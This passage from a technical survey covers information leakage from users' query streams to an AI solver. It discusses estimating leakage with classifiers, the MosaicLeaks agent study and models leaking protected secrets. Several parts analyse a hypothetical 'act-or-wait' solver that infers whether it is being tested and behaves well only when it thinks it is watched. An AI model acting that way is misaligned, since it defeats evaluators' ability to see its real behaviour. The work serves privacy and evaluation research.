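The analyst starts with the last query. For every posterior the solver might hold before it, they find the answer that would make that query most revealing. They then move back one query and repeat, using the values already found. Looking ahead matters because an answer that reveals nothing by itself can make a later query very revealing. In the envelope example, the first note usually reveals nothing about the secret bit, but it shows the attacker where to look.

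The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of steps. With three kinds of problem, two kinds of answer and ten steps, a simple version of the method must store up to 363 million posteriors. When there are too many actions to list, Boreale and Pampaloni show that even deciding whether a single action could leak anything is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely. An assessment can probably evaluate a few ways of answering, but not every answer a solver could write.

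Adapting doesn't change what an attacker can learn in the long run. One who can repeat every action eventually learns which group of indistinguishable secrets the true one belongs to. Two goals are indistinguishable only if their rows are identical after every possible answer. Design 1 hides the difference between transit and evacuation planning as long as users send ordinary problems, but not if the solver can offer a cheap plan and a fast plan and the interface passes the user's choice back.

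The simplest defence is for users to write all their problems before reading any answers. This prevents the solver from using its answers to steer later problems, but it also rules out follow-up questions. A less drastic option is to allow only a few fixed forms of answer, which makes the leakage feasible to calculate. The limit from counting queries holds however the solver answers, because it covers every possible history of queries and answers.

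### Streams that leak slowly and streams that leak fast

Over a long stream, how fast the leakage grows may matter more than the number of bits. Mestel considers a deterministic system with finitely many internal states between two parties who both act at every step. Here the parties are the users and the solver, and the system is the interface between them. He proves that the most the solver can learn in n steps either grows in proportion to n or grows no faster than the logarithm of n, so it cannot grow like the square root of n, for example.

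He derives this by counting possible outcomes. A solver can't leak more by choosing its answers at random, because it could make all the random choices beforehand, and at least one of the resulting fixed plans would leak at least as much as the average. For a fixed plan, his rule gives the leakage as the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, so the capacity is the logarithm for the plan that allows the most different sequences. That number grows either like a power of n or exponentially, so the capacity grows either logarithmically or linearly in n.

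A system that relays one of two messages at each step is in the fast case, since it carries 1,000 bits in 1,000 steps. Mestel's example of the slow case is a scheduler for a shared resource. One party can take over the resource once and give it back once, after which the other party keeps it. The other party learns only when the takeover began and ended. In 1,000 steps there are about half a million ways to choose those two moments, so the leak is about 19 bits. Mestel also gives an algorithm that determines which case a system is in, in time polynomial in the system's size.

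He suggests calling the slow case safe and the fast case dangerous, because a logarithmic leak speeds up the search for a secret key far less than a linear one. He adds that these labels won't suit every situation, and they suit users' goals badly. Any interface that lets people keep choosing between two kinds of problem is in the fast case, including every interface in the four-goal example. With only four goals, even a slow leak is soon too much, since the scheduler allows six possible choices in four steps, already more than the number of goals.

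The classification is more useful for data such as a log of when people use the solver. If the solver receives only the start and end times of one session, leakage grows logarithmically with the length of the log. If it receives a minute-by-minute record of activity, leakage grows linearly. The theorem doesn't cover interfaces that add random noise, and Mestel leaves the growth of leakage in probabilistic systems as an open problem.

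### When the goal changes partway

All of these limits on the four goals assume that the user keeps one goal throughout. If a user picks a new goal at random for each problem, earlier queries give no information about the current goal, and the solver's chance of naming it stays at 50 percent. But the leakage about the whole history of goals grows by one bit with each query, as it does for unrelated users.

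Most projects fall between the two. Suppose again that the user keeps the goal nine times in ten and otherwise switches to one of the other three at random. After two queries, the solver names the current goal correctly 59.6 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent if the goal never changed. The gap starts small but grows, because old queries become less relevant. Even if the solver were told the previous goal before each problem, it would name the current one only 92 percent of the time. With a fixed goal, its accuracy approaches 100 percent as queries accumulate, without that help.

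Switching goals therefore protects the current goal but gives the solver more to learn in total. Each new problem adds about 0.63 bits to the entropy of the user's goal history, so the solver can keep learning as long as the stream lasts. Leakage about the current goal matters if the concern is that the solver will try to please today's reviewers, while leakage about the whole history matters if the concern is that it will build a profile of an organisation.

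A solver that wrongly assumes the user's goal is fixed can also become too confident. In the four-goal example, if it received a placement problem followed by a scheduling problem, it would conclude that the user was certainly testing it. If users can switch goals, the same pair could also come from a chip designer who has moved on to evacuation planning, and the probability of a test is 83 percent. The act-or-wait solver waits in either case, so this mistake doesn't change its choice. But for a solver that behaves well only when it is sure of being watched, occasional changes of goal would make tests harder to recognise.

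The rule for adding capacities still works when goals change, if the secret is the whole history and K covers every table that might apply. The long-run limit no longer holds, because the distinct rows are now histories, and their number grows with the stream. Adaptive answers can also matter more when goals change. Mestel reports that Mardziel and colleagues, studying secrets that change over time, showed that an adaptive adversary can learn far more than a passive one, but left the worst case over all strategies to future work. Mestel's theorem settles the worst case only for deterministic systems.

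## Estimating leakage from samples

Every exact figure so far came from a channel table, which nobody has for real users. An analyst can instead collect query streams whose senders' goals are known and measure how well a program learns to identify the goal from the stream. Researchers call this a black-box approach because the analyst doesn't have to specify how goals lead to problems.

### A procedure

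1. Fix a list of goals and decide how common each one is.
2. For each goal, collect query streams from people who have it, or ask people or language models to write streams as if they had it.
3. Put some of the streams aside as a test set.
4. Train a classifier, a program that reads a stream and names a goal, on the rest.
5. Compare how often the classifier is right on the test set with how often the best guess would be right without any queries.

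Suppose a classifier identifies the right goal for 200 of 400 one-problem streams from the four-goal example, with 100 streams for each goal. The best guess without a query is right 25 percent of the time, so the query doubles the chance of success, and the estimated min-entropy leakage is 1 bit.

The streams should be as long as the ones the solver will receive. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between pairs of AI agents, each holding a user's personal details. The rate of inappropriate disclosure rose by up to a factor of three when conversations grew from one turn to six. They counted facts that an agent stated outright, so their rates are not in bits. A test on single problems would probably miss any similar growth in leakage over a solver's query stream.

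Invented streams are the weakest part of the procedure, because a language model told to write as an evacuation planner may mention hurricanes in every problem, which real planners don't do. The goals then look easier to tell apart than they are. But only the test set has to be real. If the analyst trains the classifier on invented streams and tests it on a few hundred streams from finished projects, its success on the test is a fair measurement, even if the training data is unrealistic.

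The analyst should also put all of each writer's streams in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the classifier may learn to recognise the person who wrote the transit streams by their phrasing. That is a real leak if the solver will keep receiving problems from the same people, but otherwise it is an artefact. For the same reason, a thousand streams by ten writers provide much less information than a thousand streams by a thousand writers.

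### Why the result is a lower bound

For each query, the classifier names one goal. Its long-run success rate is the sum, over queries, of the joint probability of the query and the goal it names:

classifier's success = Σ P(guess) × P(query | guess) ≤ Σ max [P(goal) × P(query | goal)]

The right-hand side is the ideal observer's success rate. In the four-goal example, a classifier that wrongly answers "transit planning" to scheduling problems, but otherwise matches the ideal observer, succeeds 7/16 (44 percent) of the time. The analyst could conclude from this that the query leaks at least 0.81 bits, while the true figure is 1 bit.

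The same inequality holds for any gain function. Romanelli et al. (2020), in *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning*, define the value of a rule as its expected gain and the g-vulnerability as the value of the best rule, so no rule's value can exceed the g-vulnerability.

A classifier that does no better than the blind guess is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaks. It may have had too few examples, or it may ignore the part of the stream that matters. A classifier that looks at each problem separately would never beat the blind guess on the users who reveal their goal by repeating a network layout or switching to another. In the four-goal example, even a perfect classifier would do no better than the blind guess at spotting tests from one query, although the act-or-wait solver gains from that query.

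The bound applies to the classifier's long-run success rate. Its score on a particular test set can be higher by luck, so the analyst needs a margin of error. Picking the best of twenty classifiers by test score makes a lucky score more likely, so the analyst then needs to score that classifier on a fresh test set.

### Counting, and its bias

The simplest estimator fills in the channel table by counting how often each query occurs with each goal. With enough data, the counts approach the true probabilities. With too little, the estimated leak is too high if the analyst computes it from the same streams that filled the table. In the extreme case where each of 400 streams is unique, each occurs with only one goal, so the table implies that the stream identifies the goal with certainty. The calculation then gives 2 bits even if users' goals have no effect on what they write.

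The bias also exists in milder cases. If the queries carry no information at all, the Shannon leakage calculated from counts still comes out, on average, at about

(number of goals − 1) × (number of queries − 1) / (1.39 × number of samples)

bits. With four goals, three kinds of problem and 400 streams, this is 0.01 bits, which is harmless. With a thousand kinds of problem and 10,000 streams it is about 0.2 bits, nearly half of the true leak in the four-goal example.

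*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) shows the effect on real data. The researchers took check-in locations from users of a location-sharing service around San Francisco, added random noise to hide them, and estimated how much the noisy location reveals about the true one. There were 400 possible true locations and 115,600 possible outputs. At the strongest noise setting, leakiEst, an older tool based on counting, estimated the min-entropy leakage at 2.59 bits, when the true value was 1.99.

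If the analyst scores the counting method on fresh streams, it underestimates leakage instead, because it guesses the most common goal for any query missing from the training data. Suppose an interface allows a million equally likely queries and an ideal observer could name the goal half the time. After 100,000 training streams, the method has seen only about 10 percent of the possible queries. By an approximation that Cherubin and colleagues give, it would be right about 27 percent of the time, barely above the 25 percent it would get by always guessing the most common goal. Similarly, they report from earlier work that if nothing is known in advance about the outputs, no estimator does better than running through all the inputs.

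### Learning from similar queries

A nearest-neighbour classifier does better on unseen queries by assuming that similar queries tend to come from the same goal. If no training query has 212 stops, it uses the goals behind queries with 211 or 213. It needs a measure of distance, which is easy to define for numbers and times and harder for text.

Cherubin and colleagues use such classifiers to estimate the *Bayes risk*, the error rate of an ideal observer, or 1 minus the observer's chance of guessing right after the query. In a simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, where noise spread each secret smoothly over neighbouring outputs, counting needed 35,016 examples to come within 5 percent of the true Bayes risk, while the nearest-neighbour rule needed 333. The two methods performed about equally well on a system with a randomly generated table, where neighbouring outputs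 are unrelated.

They also built a system to defeat the nearest-neighbour rule, in which adjacent outputs always belong to different secrets. On this system, counting needed 22,908 examples and the nearest-neighbour rule needed 29,863. Queries to a solver could show this alternating pattern if transit planners always sent problems with an even number of stops and everyone else sent problems with an odd number.

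A rule that consults only one neighbour can keep failing however many examples it has when there are infinitely many possible outputs, as with exact arrival times. Taking a vote among k neighbours fixes this if k grows with the number of examples, but more slowly, for instance as the logarithm of that number. Such a rule is *universally consistent*, meaning that its error rate approaches the Bayes risk for every distribution as the examples accumulate. Cherubin and colleagues point out that any universally consistent learning method can therefore serve as a leakage estimator.

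Convergence may take a long time, however, and no method converges fastest on every distribution. The no-free-lunch theorem in machine learning shows that, averaged over all possible distributions, every learning rule does equally well on inputs absent from the training data, including random guessing. Cherubin and colleagues conclude that an analyst should run several estimators and keep the one that converges soonest, which is how their tool works. The theorem gives every distribution equal weight, including vast numbers with no patterns. Real queries have patterns, so some methods will do better than others on them, but the analyst can't know in advance which.

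F-BLEAU gives no confidence intervals for the Bayes risk, and Cherubin and colleagues note that for continuous outputs no method can provide them without stronger assumptions. An analyst can still put a margin of error on a classifier's own success rate, but they don't do this in one of their examples, where the response times of electronic passports revealed whether an attacker had encountered a passport before. After a fix, leakiEst found no evidence of a leak in two of the four sets of timings. F-BLEAU's classifiers were right 51 and 54 percent of the time on those two sets, which Cherubin and colleagues take as proof that an attack exists. With about a thousand examples, one standard error is at least 1.6 points, so 54 percent is moderate evidence and 51 percent is none.

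In principle, one inequality gives an upper bound on leakage from samples. It concerns a rule that guesses a user's goal by copying the goal of the earlier user who sent the most similar query. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that, with unlimited data and four goals, this rule's error rate is at most R × (2 − 4R/3), where R is the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate any observer can achieve. In the four-goal example the rule is wrong 59.7 percent of the time, so R must be at least 0.41, and no observer can be right more than 59 percent of the time, compared with a true limit of 50 percent. The argument fails with limited data, since the rule may be wrong simply because no earlier query is similar enough. With a few hundred streams of free text, the rule might do no better than chance, and the inequality would then wrongly imply that the text leaks nothing.

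### Estimating other kinds of gain

A classifier trained to predict the user's goal is suitable when the solver's task is to identify that goal. For other gain functions, Romanelli and Palamidessi change the training data so that an ordinary classifier learns the best action instead. They replace each example with copies labelled with actions, and the number of copies for each action equals its gain for that example's goal.

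For the act-or-wait solver that loses 4 if caught, adding 4 to every gain makes them all non-negative. Acting then gives 5 in real use and 0 in a test, and waiting always gives 4. The training data therefore includes each real user's stream nine times, five labelled "act" and four labelled "wait", and each tester's stream four times, all labelled "wait". Among routing problems, "act" is the more common label because six out of seven come from real users. Among placement and scheduling problems, "wait" is more common. The exact calculation gave the same choices.

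The analyst then scores the classifier on untouched test streams with the original gains. The copied training streams are not new evidence, so they don't reduce the margin of error. Large or fractional gains can make the training data too big to handle, and Romanelli and Palamidessi offer an alternative for analysts who can collect streams for any goal they choose. The analyst picks an action at random, favouring those with high expected gains, then picks a goal in proportion to how often it occurs and how much the action would gain under it, and collects a stream for that goal. In their experiments, which included noisy locations, medical records and password timings, the learned estimates were far more accurate than counting when there were many possible outputs.

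### How many streams are enough

Romanelli and Palamidessi give a formula for the size of the test set. To measure a classifier's expected gain to within ε, with a probability of at most Δ of missing by more, it is enough to have

(2σ² + 2rε/3) / ε² × ln(2/Δ)

test streams, where σ² is the variance of the gain and r is the range between the smallest and largest gain. For a classifier that is right about half the time, σ² is 1/4 and r is 1. With Δ at 5 percent:

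| Margin of error | Test streams |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 210 |
| 5 points | 790 |
| 2 points | 4,700 |
| 1 point | 18,700 |

The formula is cautious. The usual normal approximation asks for about 385 streams for a margin of 5 points.

For the classifier that got 200 out of 400 right, the analyst can be 95 percent confident that its long-run success rate is above 45.9 percent, which supports a claim of at least 0.88 bits of leakage. The upper end of the interval limits only this classifier's success rate, and another classifier might do better.

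Small leaks take more data to detect. The analyst needs about 480 test streams to have an 80 percent chance of showing that a classifier with 30 percent accuracy does better than 25 percent, using a one-sided test at the 5 percent significance level. Rare leaks are even harder to detect, because if one stream in a thousand fully reveals its sender's goal, the average barely changes, and the analyst needs about 3,000 streams for a 95 percent chance that the test set includes even one such stream.

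Training usually needs far more data than testing. A second formula from the same paper gives the number of training streams that guarantees a nearly optimal rule, which depends on the number of possible rules. With three kinds of problem and four goals, there are 64 possible rules, and about 6,500 training streams guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, a rule within 5 points of the best. With 1,024 templates, there are 4^1024 possible rules, and the same guarantee requires about 1.2 million streams. Romanelli and Palamidessi stress that these are worst-case numbers and that their experiments needed much less data. An analyst with a few thousand streams of free text has no such guarantee, but the lower bound from the test set is still valid.

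### Mutual information from samples

Classifiers can also give a lower bound on Shannon leakage if they assign a probability to every goal. For each test stream, the analyst computes log2(1/p), where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true goal, and then averages these values. An ideal observer's average is the entropy that remains after the query, and any other observer's average is higher. The prior entropy minus the classifier's average is therefore at most the Shannon leakage. In the four-goal example, an average of 1.6 bits would give a lower bound of 0.4 bits, and the true leakage is 0.52 bits.

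This works well for a short list of goals. If the secret is a free-text description of a project, nobody can list its values, and researchers turn to neural estimators instead. One that Cherubin and colleagues mention, by Belghazi and colleagues, trains a network to give a score to each pair of a secret and an observation. High scores should go to true pairs, and low ones to pairs that the analyst has mismatched on purpose. The mutual information is at least

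(average score of true pairs) − log2(average of 2^score over mismatched pairs)

The inequality holds for true averages, but a few mismatched pairs with very high scores can dominate the second average. A sample that misses them makes the estimate too high, so the estimate can exceed the real value even though the formula is for a lower bound.

In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2020), David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved that if a method gives a reliable lower bound on mutual information for every possible distribution, the bound it reports from N samples can grow at most in proportion to the logarithm of N.

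Suppose the secret is the sender's identity, one of 8.6 billion equally likely people, and each stream reveals it exactly, leaking 33 bits. The analyst collects 1,000 streams and finds 1,000 different people. But with only 50 million possible senders, 1,000 streams would also come from 1,000 different people 99 percent of the time, and the leak would be 25.6 bits. The sample doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a method that is reliable in both can't establish a leak of more than 25.6 bits. Doubling the sample raises this cap by two bits.

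The limit disappears if the analyst knows the prior. For example, if there are known to be 8.6 billion equally likely senders, and a classifier names the right one in all 1,000 tests, its error rate is very probably below 0.3 percent. Fano's inequality then gives a leak of at least 32.9 bits. The list of goals and probabilities that the procedure requires is therefore useful even when it is crude.

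### MosaicLeaks

The closest published experiment to a solver's query stream uses AI research agents that search the web. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 tasks in which an agent answers a chain of questions, usually using both a company's private documents and public web pages. Each answer is needed for a later question. For example, an agent might learn from an internal file that a shop's online traffic grew by 15 percent, then have to search the web for something else that was 15 percent. The companies and their documents are synthetic.

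The observer is a language model that sees only the agent's web queries, in order. It doesn't see the private documents, the searches within them, the agent's reasoning or its answers, so it is in much the same position as a solver. Gurung and colleagues measure three kinds of leakage. Intent leakage means the observer can work out at least one of the questions the agent is researching. Answer leakage means it can answer a question about a private fact. Full-information leakage means it can state a true private fact without being asked. The headline rate leaves out intent leakage and counts a task as leaking if any answer or claim is at least partly right.

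A small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained in two ways. One rewarded it only for doing the task well. The other also penalized it whenever a separate classifier judged that a batch of queries, alone or combined with earlier ones, revealed private facts.

| Share of tasks | Untrained | Trained for task success | Trained with privacy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent answers every question | 48.7% | 59.3% | 58.1% |
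| Headline leakage | 34.0% | 51.8% | 6.5% |
| Answer leakage | 18.7% | 28.5% | 3.5% |
| Full-information leakage | 11.7% | 17.1% | 0.6% |
| Intent leakage | 51.1% | 63.5% | 24.2% |

Training for success alone made the agent send 7.4 web queries per task instead of 3.8, which gave the observer more evidence. The agent trained with the penalty sent 5.1 and still leaked far less, mainly because it worded its queries differently. It named the company in 17 percent of them, compared with 43 percent for the untrained model. Penalising batches only for what they leaked on their own left headline leakage at 15.1 percent, and penalising them only for what they added to earlier batches left it at 14.5 percent. Leakage fell to 6.5 percent only when both penalties were used, as the theory of query streams would suggest.

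Warning the agent in its instructions to be careful was much less reliable. The warning cut leakage from 9.7 to 1.9 percent for one larger model and had no effect on another. A filter that removed every name and figure it detected in the untrained Qwen agent's queries cut leakage to 3.8 percent, but the agent then completed only 42.5 percent of its tasks.

All these rates depend on the observer. On 100 of the test tasks, Gurung and colleagues replaced their usual observer, StepFun-3.5-Flash, with a stronger model, Opus 4.7:

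| | Untrained | Trained for task success | Trained with privacy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline leakage, usual observer | 38.3% | 49.7% | 7.3% |
| Headline leakage, stronger observer | 52.0% | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Intent leakage, usual observer | 51.3% | 71.0% | 19.0% |
| Intent leakage, stronger observer | 96.3% | 99.0% | 75.7% |

The three agents stay in the same order, but the bottom row shows that the stronger observer worked out what somebody was researching for three quarters of the tasks, even after privacy training. This matters for users who want to hide a goal, because their research topic is much closer to that goal than any particular figure in their files. The training never discouraged agents from revealing the topic, because its labels treated a guessed topic as harmless. Opus 4.7 also graded its own runs, and the two models agreed only loosely about intent, so more generous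 grading may explain part of the rise.

Converting these rates to bits of leakage requires knowing how often the observer would guess correctly without seeing any queries, and Gurung and colleagues report no run that measures this. Many of the private facts are round percentages, which a blind guess could get right. If the best blind guess would succeed in 1 percent of tasks, the untrained agent's 34 percent would be a rise of 5.1 bits, but if it would succeed in 10 percent, the rise would be only 1.8 bits.

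One of their other results suggests the blind rate is low. An untrained Gemma model sent 0.3 web queries per task on average, so at least 70 percent of its tasks involved none, and its headline leakage was 0.7 percent. But the observer is instructed to abstain unless the queries reveal the answer, so its rate without queries would understate how often an observer that always guessed could be right. A proper baseline needs an observer that has to guess every time, both with and without the queries.

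The design has other limits. The usual observer also wrote the list of private facts and labelled the training data for the penalty. The agents learned to evade one kind of observer, and nobody trained a new observer on their altered queries.

### Secrets in routine outputs

*Can You Keep a Secret?* found that a model's stories can give away a word it was told to hide. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of measurements of this kind of leak, with baselines. The researchers gave eight commercial models a secret number to protect, made harmless and unrelated requests, and trained a separate decoder on each model's replies. All eight models refused to reveal the number when asked directly.

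With two-digit secrets, an observer who has no information has 6.64 bits of uncertainty. After reading the replies, the decoder had 0.54 bits left for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.06 bits for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from the probabilities the decoder gave to the true digits, as in the method for Shannon leakage above, so the replies leaked at least 6.1 and 4.6 bits. With four-digit secrets, the decoder recovered the whole number 82 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with once in 10,000 for a blind guess. That is a min-entropy leakage of about 13 bits out of a possible 13.3. These results are for the best of many combinations of request and decoder, so they probably overstate the leakage slightly.

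For two of the models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, the decoder did no better than chance on numbers of four digits or more. There may have been no leak, or the decoder may have missed it.

Models that avoided the protected value more consistently leaked more, and leakage also depended heavily on how the instruction to keep the secret was worded. For Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder predicted each digit correctly 5 percent of the time when the instruction was a terse sentence and 64 percent of the time when it was a long policy.

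The result for personal facts is more modest and probably more relevant to users' goals. Fairoze and colleagues trained a classifier to infer facts such as a health condition or a financial event from the ordinary replies Claude Opus 4.6 wrote on a user's behalf. They compared it with a language model that read the replies and judged whether they disclosed the fact. The score, the rate of true alarms minus the rate of false alarms, was 0.319 for the classifier and 0.058 for the language model. Adding 1 to this score gives the sum of the column maxima for a yes-or-no secret, so the replies had a min-capacity of at least 0.40 bits, while the language model's score alone would give a bound of 0.08 bits. At the language model's low rate of false alarms, the classifier caught 14 percent of true cases and the language model caught 8 percent.

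In these experiments the model holds the secret and the observer reads its output. With a solver the roles are reversed, because the users hold the secret and the model reads their problems. But if users have an AI assistant write the problems, that assistant is in the same position as the model in the experiments, and may have the whole project in its context. A person who checks each problem for giveaways before it goes to the solver would have the same task as the observer.

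## Allowing for what the solver is able to compute

When a classifier fails to work out users' goals from their problems, either the problems contain no information about the goals or the classifier can't extract it. Shannon leakage, min-entropy leakage and capacity don't account for the second possibility, because they are defined for an observer who applies Bayes' rule perfectly, however much computing that takes. Such an observer could read messages protected by public-key encryption without the private key, which is believed to be infeasible for any real observer.

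### An encrypted goal

Suppose each user in the four-goal example attaches a note stating their goal, encrypted so that only a colleague can read it. In public-key encryption, the colleague publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps a secret key for decrypting. The solver sees the public key and the encrypted note.

An observer with unlimited time can always read the note. *Impossibility of perfectly secret PKE* (2020) gives a short proof, in which the observer runs the key-generation program until it produces the same public key, together with a secret key that fits it. If the scheme never makes decryption errors, that secret key must decrypt the note correctly. Panny (2020), in *Guess what?!*, proves the same result to refute recurring claims that one scheme is an exception.

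The note therefore leaks two bits, and an ideal observer can identify every user's goal. But if the key program starts from 128 random bits, the search could take 3.4 × 10^38 runs, which is more than ten trillion years at a billion billion runs a second, so a real solver's chance of identifying the goal stays at 25 percent.

This depends on the encryption adding randomness. If the same goal always produced the same ciphertext, the solver could encrypt each of the four goals with the public key and see which result matched. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali proposed a randomised scheme and proved that, if a certain problem about large numbers is hard, an efficient program can compute nothing about a message from its ciphertext that it couldn't compute without the ciphertext.

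Users can't hide their goals this way in the problems themselves, because the solver has to read those.

### The formula

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that depends on who is observing. The analyst chooses a set of predictors that represents what the observer can compute, such as all neural networks of a certain design. Each predictor reads a query, or nothing, and gives a probability for every goal. Its loss is log2(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the true goal. *Usable information* is the fall in the lowest average loss that the set can achieve:

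usable information = min [average loss without the query] − min [average loss with the query]

Each minimum is taken over all the predictors in the set. The set must allow a predictor to ignore the query, which ensures that usable information is never negative.

If the set contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon leakage. With a smaller set, it is usually lower. In the four-goal example, a solver that can't tell routing problems from scheduling problems can use 0.41 of the 0.52 bits in a query. The classifier method for estimating Shannon leakage calculates the same difference in loss. A weak classifier gives a result below the Shannon leakage, which is an error when estimating leakage but correct for usable information if the classifier is the best in its set.

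Usable information can exceed Shannon leakage if the predictors' possible outputs don't include the prior. Suppose one user in ten is a tester, and the predictors can give only probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1. Without a query, the best prediction is 1/2, which gives a loss of 1 bit. A query that reveals whether the user is a tester cuts the loss to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit, although the secret has only 0.47 bits of entropy. An analyst can avoid this by adding the prior to the possible outputs.

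Usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other, whereas Shannon leakage is symmetric. For example, two large primes are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product, so they contain far more usable information about the product than the product does about them.

### Scoring one query at a time

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, added a version for single cases:

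pointwise usable information = log2( probability of the true goal with the query / probability without it )

The two probabilities come from the best predictor given the query and the best one without it. For an ideal observer in the four-goal example, a chip designer's placement problem scores log2(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.58 bits. The designer's routing problem scores −0.81 bits, because it makes chip layout look less likely. This score is the accuracy measure of Clarkson and colleagues, applied to trained predictors instead of an observer's beliefs.

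The scores for all users average 0.52 bits, but they differ by goal:

| Goal | Average pointwise score |
|---|---|
| Chip layout | 0.99 bits |
| Transit planning | 0.50 bits |
| Evacuation planning | 0.44 bits |
| Testing the solver | 0.14 bits |

These averages show which users a query exposes most. They are not the usable information for each group, because the predictors learned from all the users. A predictor trained only on chip designers would always predict "chip layout", with or without a query, so that group's usable information would be zero.

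Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate usable information by training a language model twice, once on the real inputs and once with an empty string in place of each input, and comparing the two models on fresh examples. On a dataset of sentence pairs, training for too long reduced the measured information well before it reduced accuracy much, because the models assigned lower probability to answers they still got right. An analyst who overtrains a classifier would therefore underestimate how much the problems reveal about users' goals.

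Ethayarajh and colleagues also alter the inputs to find where the information comes from. A set of online posts labelled for hate speech contained 0.724 bits of information about the labels that the language model BERT could use. After they deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained. An analyst could similarly delete everything from users' problems except the file format or the stop coordinates.

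### A parity that a linear predictor cannot read

Suppose users are equally likely to be planning transit or an evacuation, and each problem may include a deadline, a budget and a map. Transit problems always include an even number of these features and evacuation problems an odd number, but the features are otherwise random. Any two features reveal nothing about the goal, but all three reveal it exactly, so a single problem leaks one bit.

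Suppose the solver can use only linear predictors. Such a predictor multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a score s, and assigns evacuation the probability 1 / (1 + e^−s). Its loss is log2(1 + e^−s) for an evacuation planner and log2(1 + e^s) for a transit planner.

Each feature is a yes half the time for both goals, so the average score, m, is also the same for both. The loss curves are convex, so the average loss is never below the loss at the average score. With the two goals equally likely, the overall loss is therefore at least

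½ log2(1 + e^−m) + ½ log2(1 + e^m) = ½ log2(2 + e^m + e^−m) ≥ ½ log2(4) = 1 bit

The predictor can achieve a loss of 1 bit without the query by giving even odds, so the usable information is zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that if data encodes a label in a highly nonlinear way, it can contain a lot of information about the label but little that linear predictors can use.

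Small changes to the predictors or the query change the result:

| Predictors | What they see | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score, converted smoothly to a probability | the three features | 0 |
| Linear score, with one probability above a cutoff and another below it | the three features | 0.19 bits |
| Linear score, converted smoothly to a probability | the three features, and whether the number of yeses is odd | 1 bit |
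| Any function | the three features | 1 bit |

In the second row, the predictor counts the yeses and leans towards evacuation if there are fewer than two. This is right for six of the eight combinations, or 75 percent of the time. The predictors in the first row could make the same guesses, but they can't attach suitable probabilities to them. A solver can therefore have zero usable information and still guess better than chance. An analyst worried about a single guess should measure the success rate of the best guessing rule the solver could compute.

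### Processing can create usable information

In the third row of the table, someone has computed whether the number of yeses is odd and added the answer to the query. This adds no Shannon information, but it raises the usable information from zero to one bit. Usable information therefore violates the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing a query can't increase what it leaks. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing only makes existing information more usable. Decrypting the users' notes would also make their contents more usable without adding information.

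The guarantee for refined interfaces can therefore fail for real solvers. For example, a program that puts routing problems into a canonical form might convert coordinates from an obscure local grid to latitude and longitude. An ideal observer gains no information from the conversion, but a solver that can interpret only latitude and longitude can now identify the city. Soares and colleagues find that the inequality may fail on single runs for an ideal observer, but that it can fail even on average for usable information.

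The solver can also make information easier to use by reasoning about it. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) measures how much each step of a written chain of reasoning lowers a language model's uncertainty about the answer to a problem. If a model writes the chain from the question alone, the chain adds no Shannon information about the answer, so any real improvement must come from making the question's information easier to use. The set of predictors should therefore depend on both the solver and how long it may reason.

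An analyst who tests only what a solver writes about a user's goal could miss some of what its internal states contain. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) measured usable information about the answer at each layer of several Llama models and generally found more in the intermediate layers than in the last one.

### A new figure for each solver

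Usable information is measured for a particular set of predictors, so a figure for one solver may not apply to another. Xu and colleagues tested methods that alter data to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a particular kind of neural network. On three standard datasets, the methods worked well against that kind but failed against others.

*Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of removing personal attributes from text, using language models as observers. Changing the observer changed 124 of 504 verdicts about which of two texts leaked less. Five of these verdicts reversed, and the other 119 gained or lost statistical significance. The ranking of two interfaces may therefore hold for a new solver even when the difference between them is no longer statistically significant.

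Duong and colleagues also show why asking an untrained solver is a poor way to measure usable information. One of their editing programs replaced clues to a person's sex with their opposites, such as "she" for "he". This misled the observer about most people in a set of medical cases, so the program got the best privacy score of all the editors tested on those cases. But when the researchers told the observer about the swap, without changing the text, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 25 to 77 percent. Usable information is defined by the best predictor in the set, and a predictor trained on labelled examples would probably have learned the swap without being told.

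Users who check their own problems for giveaways also test only for information that a person could use, and a machine may be able to use more. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They asked a language model whether it would select each product, then trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict its decisions from the listings. Listings written after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more usable information about these decisions, over 40 percent of the largest possible increase. A human study found little or no change in the information people could use. These results show that text can become more informative to a machine without becoming more informative to people. However, the secret here was the model's decision rather than the seller's purpose, and the data were observational, so they don't show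 that sellers intended the change.

### Computational entropy

Cryptographers had already developed ways to measure uncertainty for observers with limited computing power. *A Convex Analysis Approach to Computational Entropy* (2013) describes three approaches, based on how far an efficient program can compress the data, how well it can predict the secret (the approach usable information takes), and whether it can tell the data from something with more real randomness.

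The third leads to *pseudoentropy*. A goal has k bits of pseudoentropy given a query if no efficient program can tell real pairs of query and goal from invented pairs in which the goal has k bits of real entropy given the query. For the encrypted note, no efficient program can tell the true goal from one picked at random, so the goal has two bits of pseudoentropy, although an ideal observer has no uncertainty about it.

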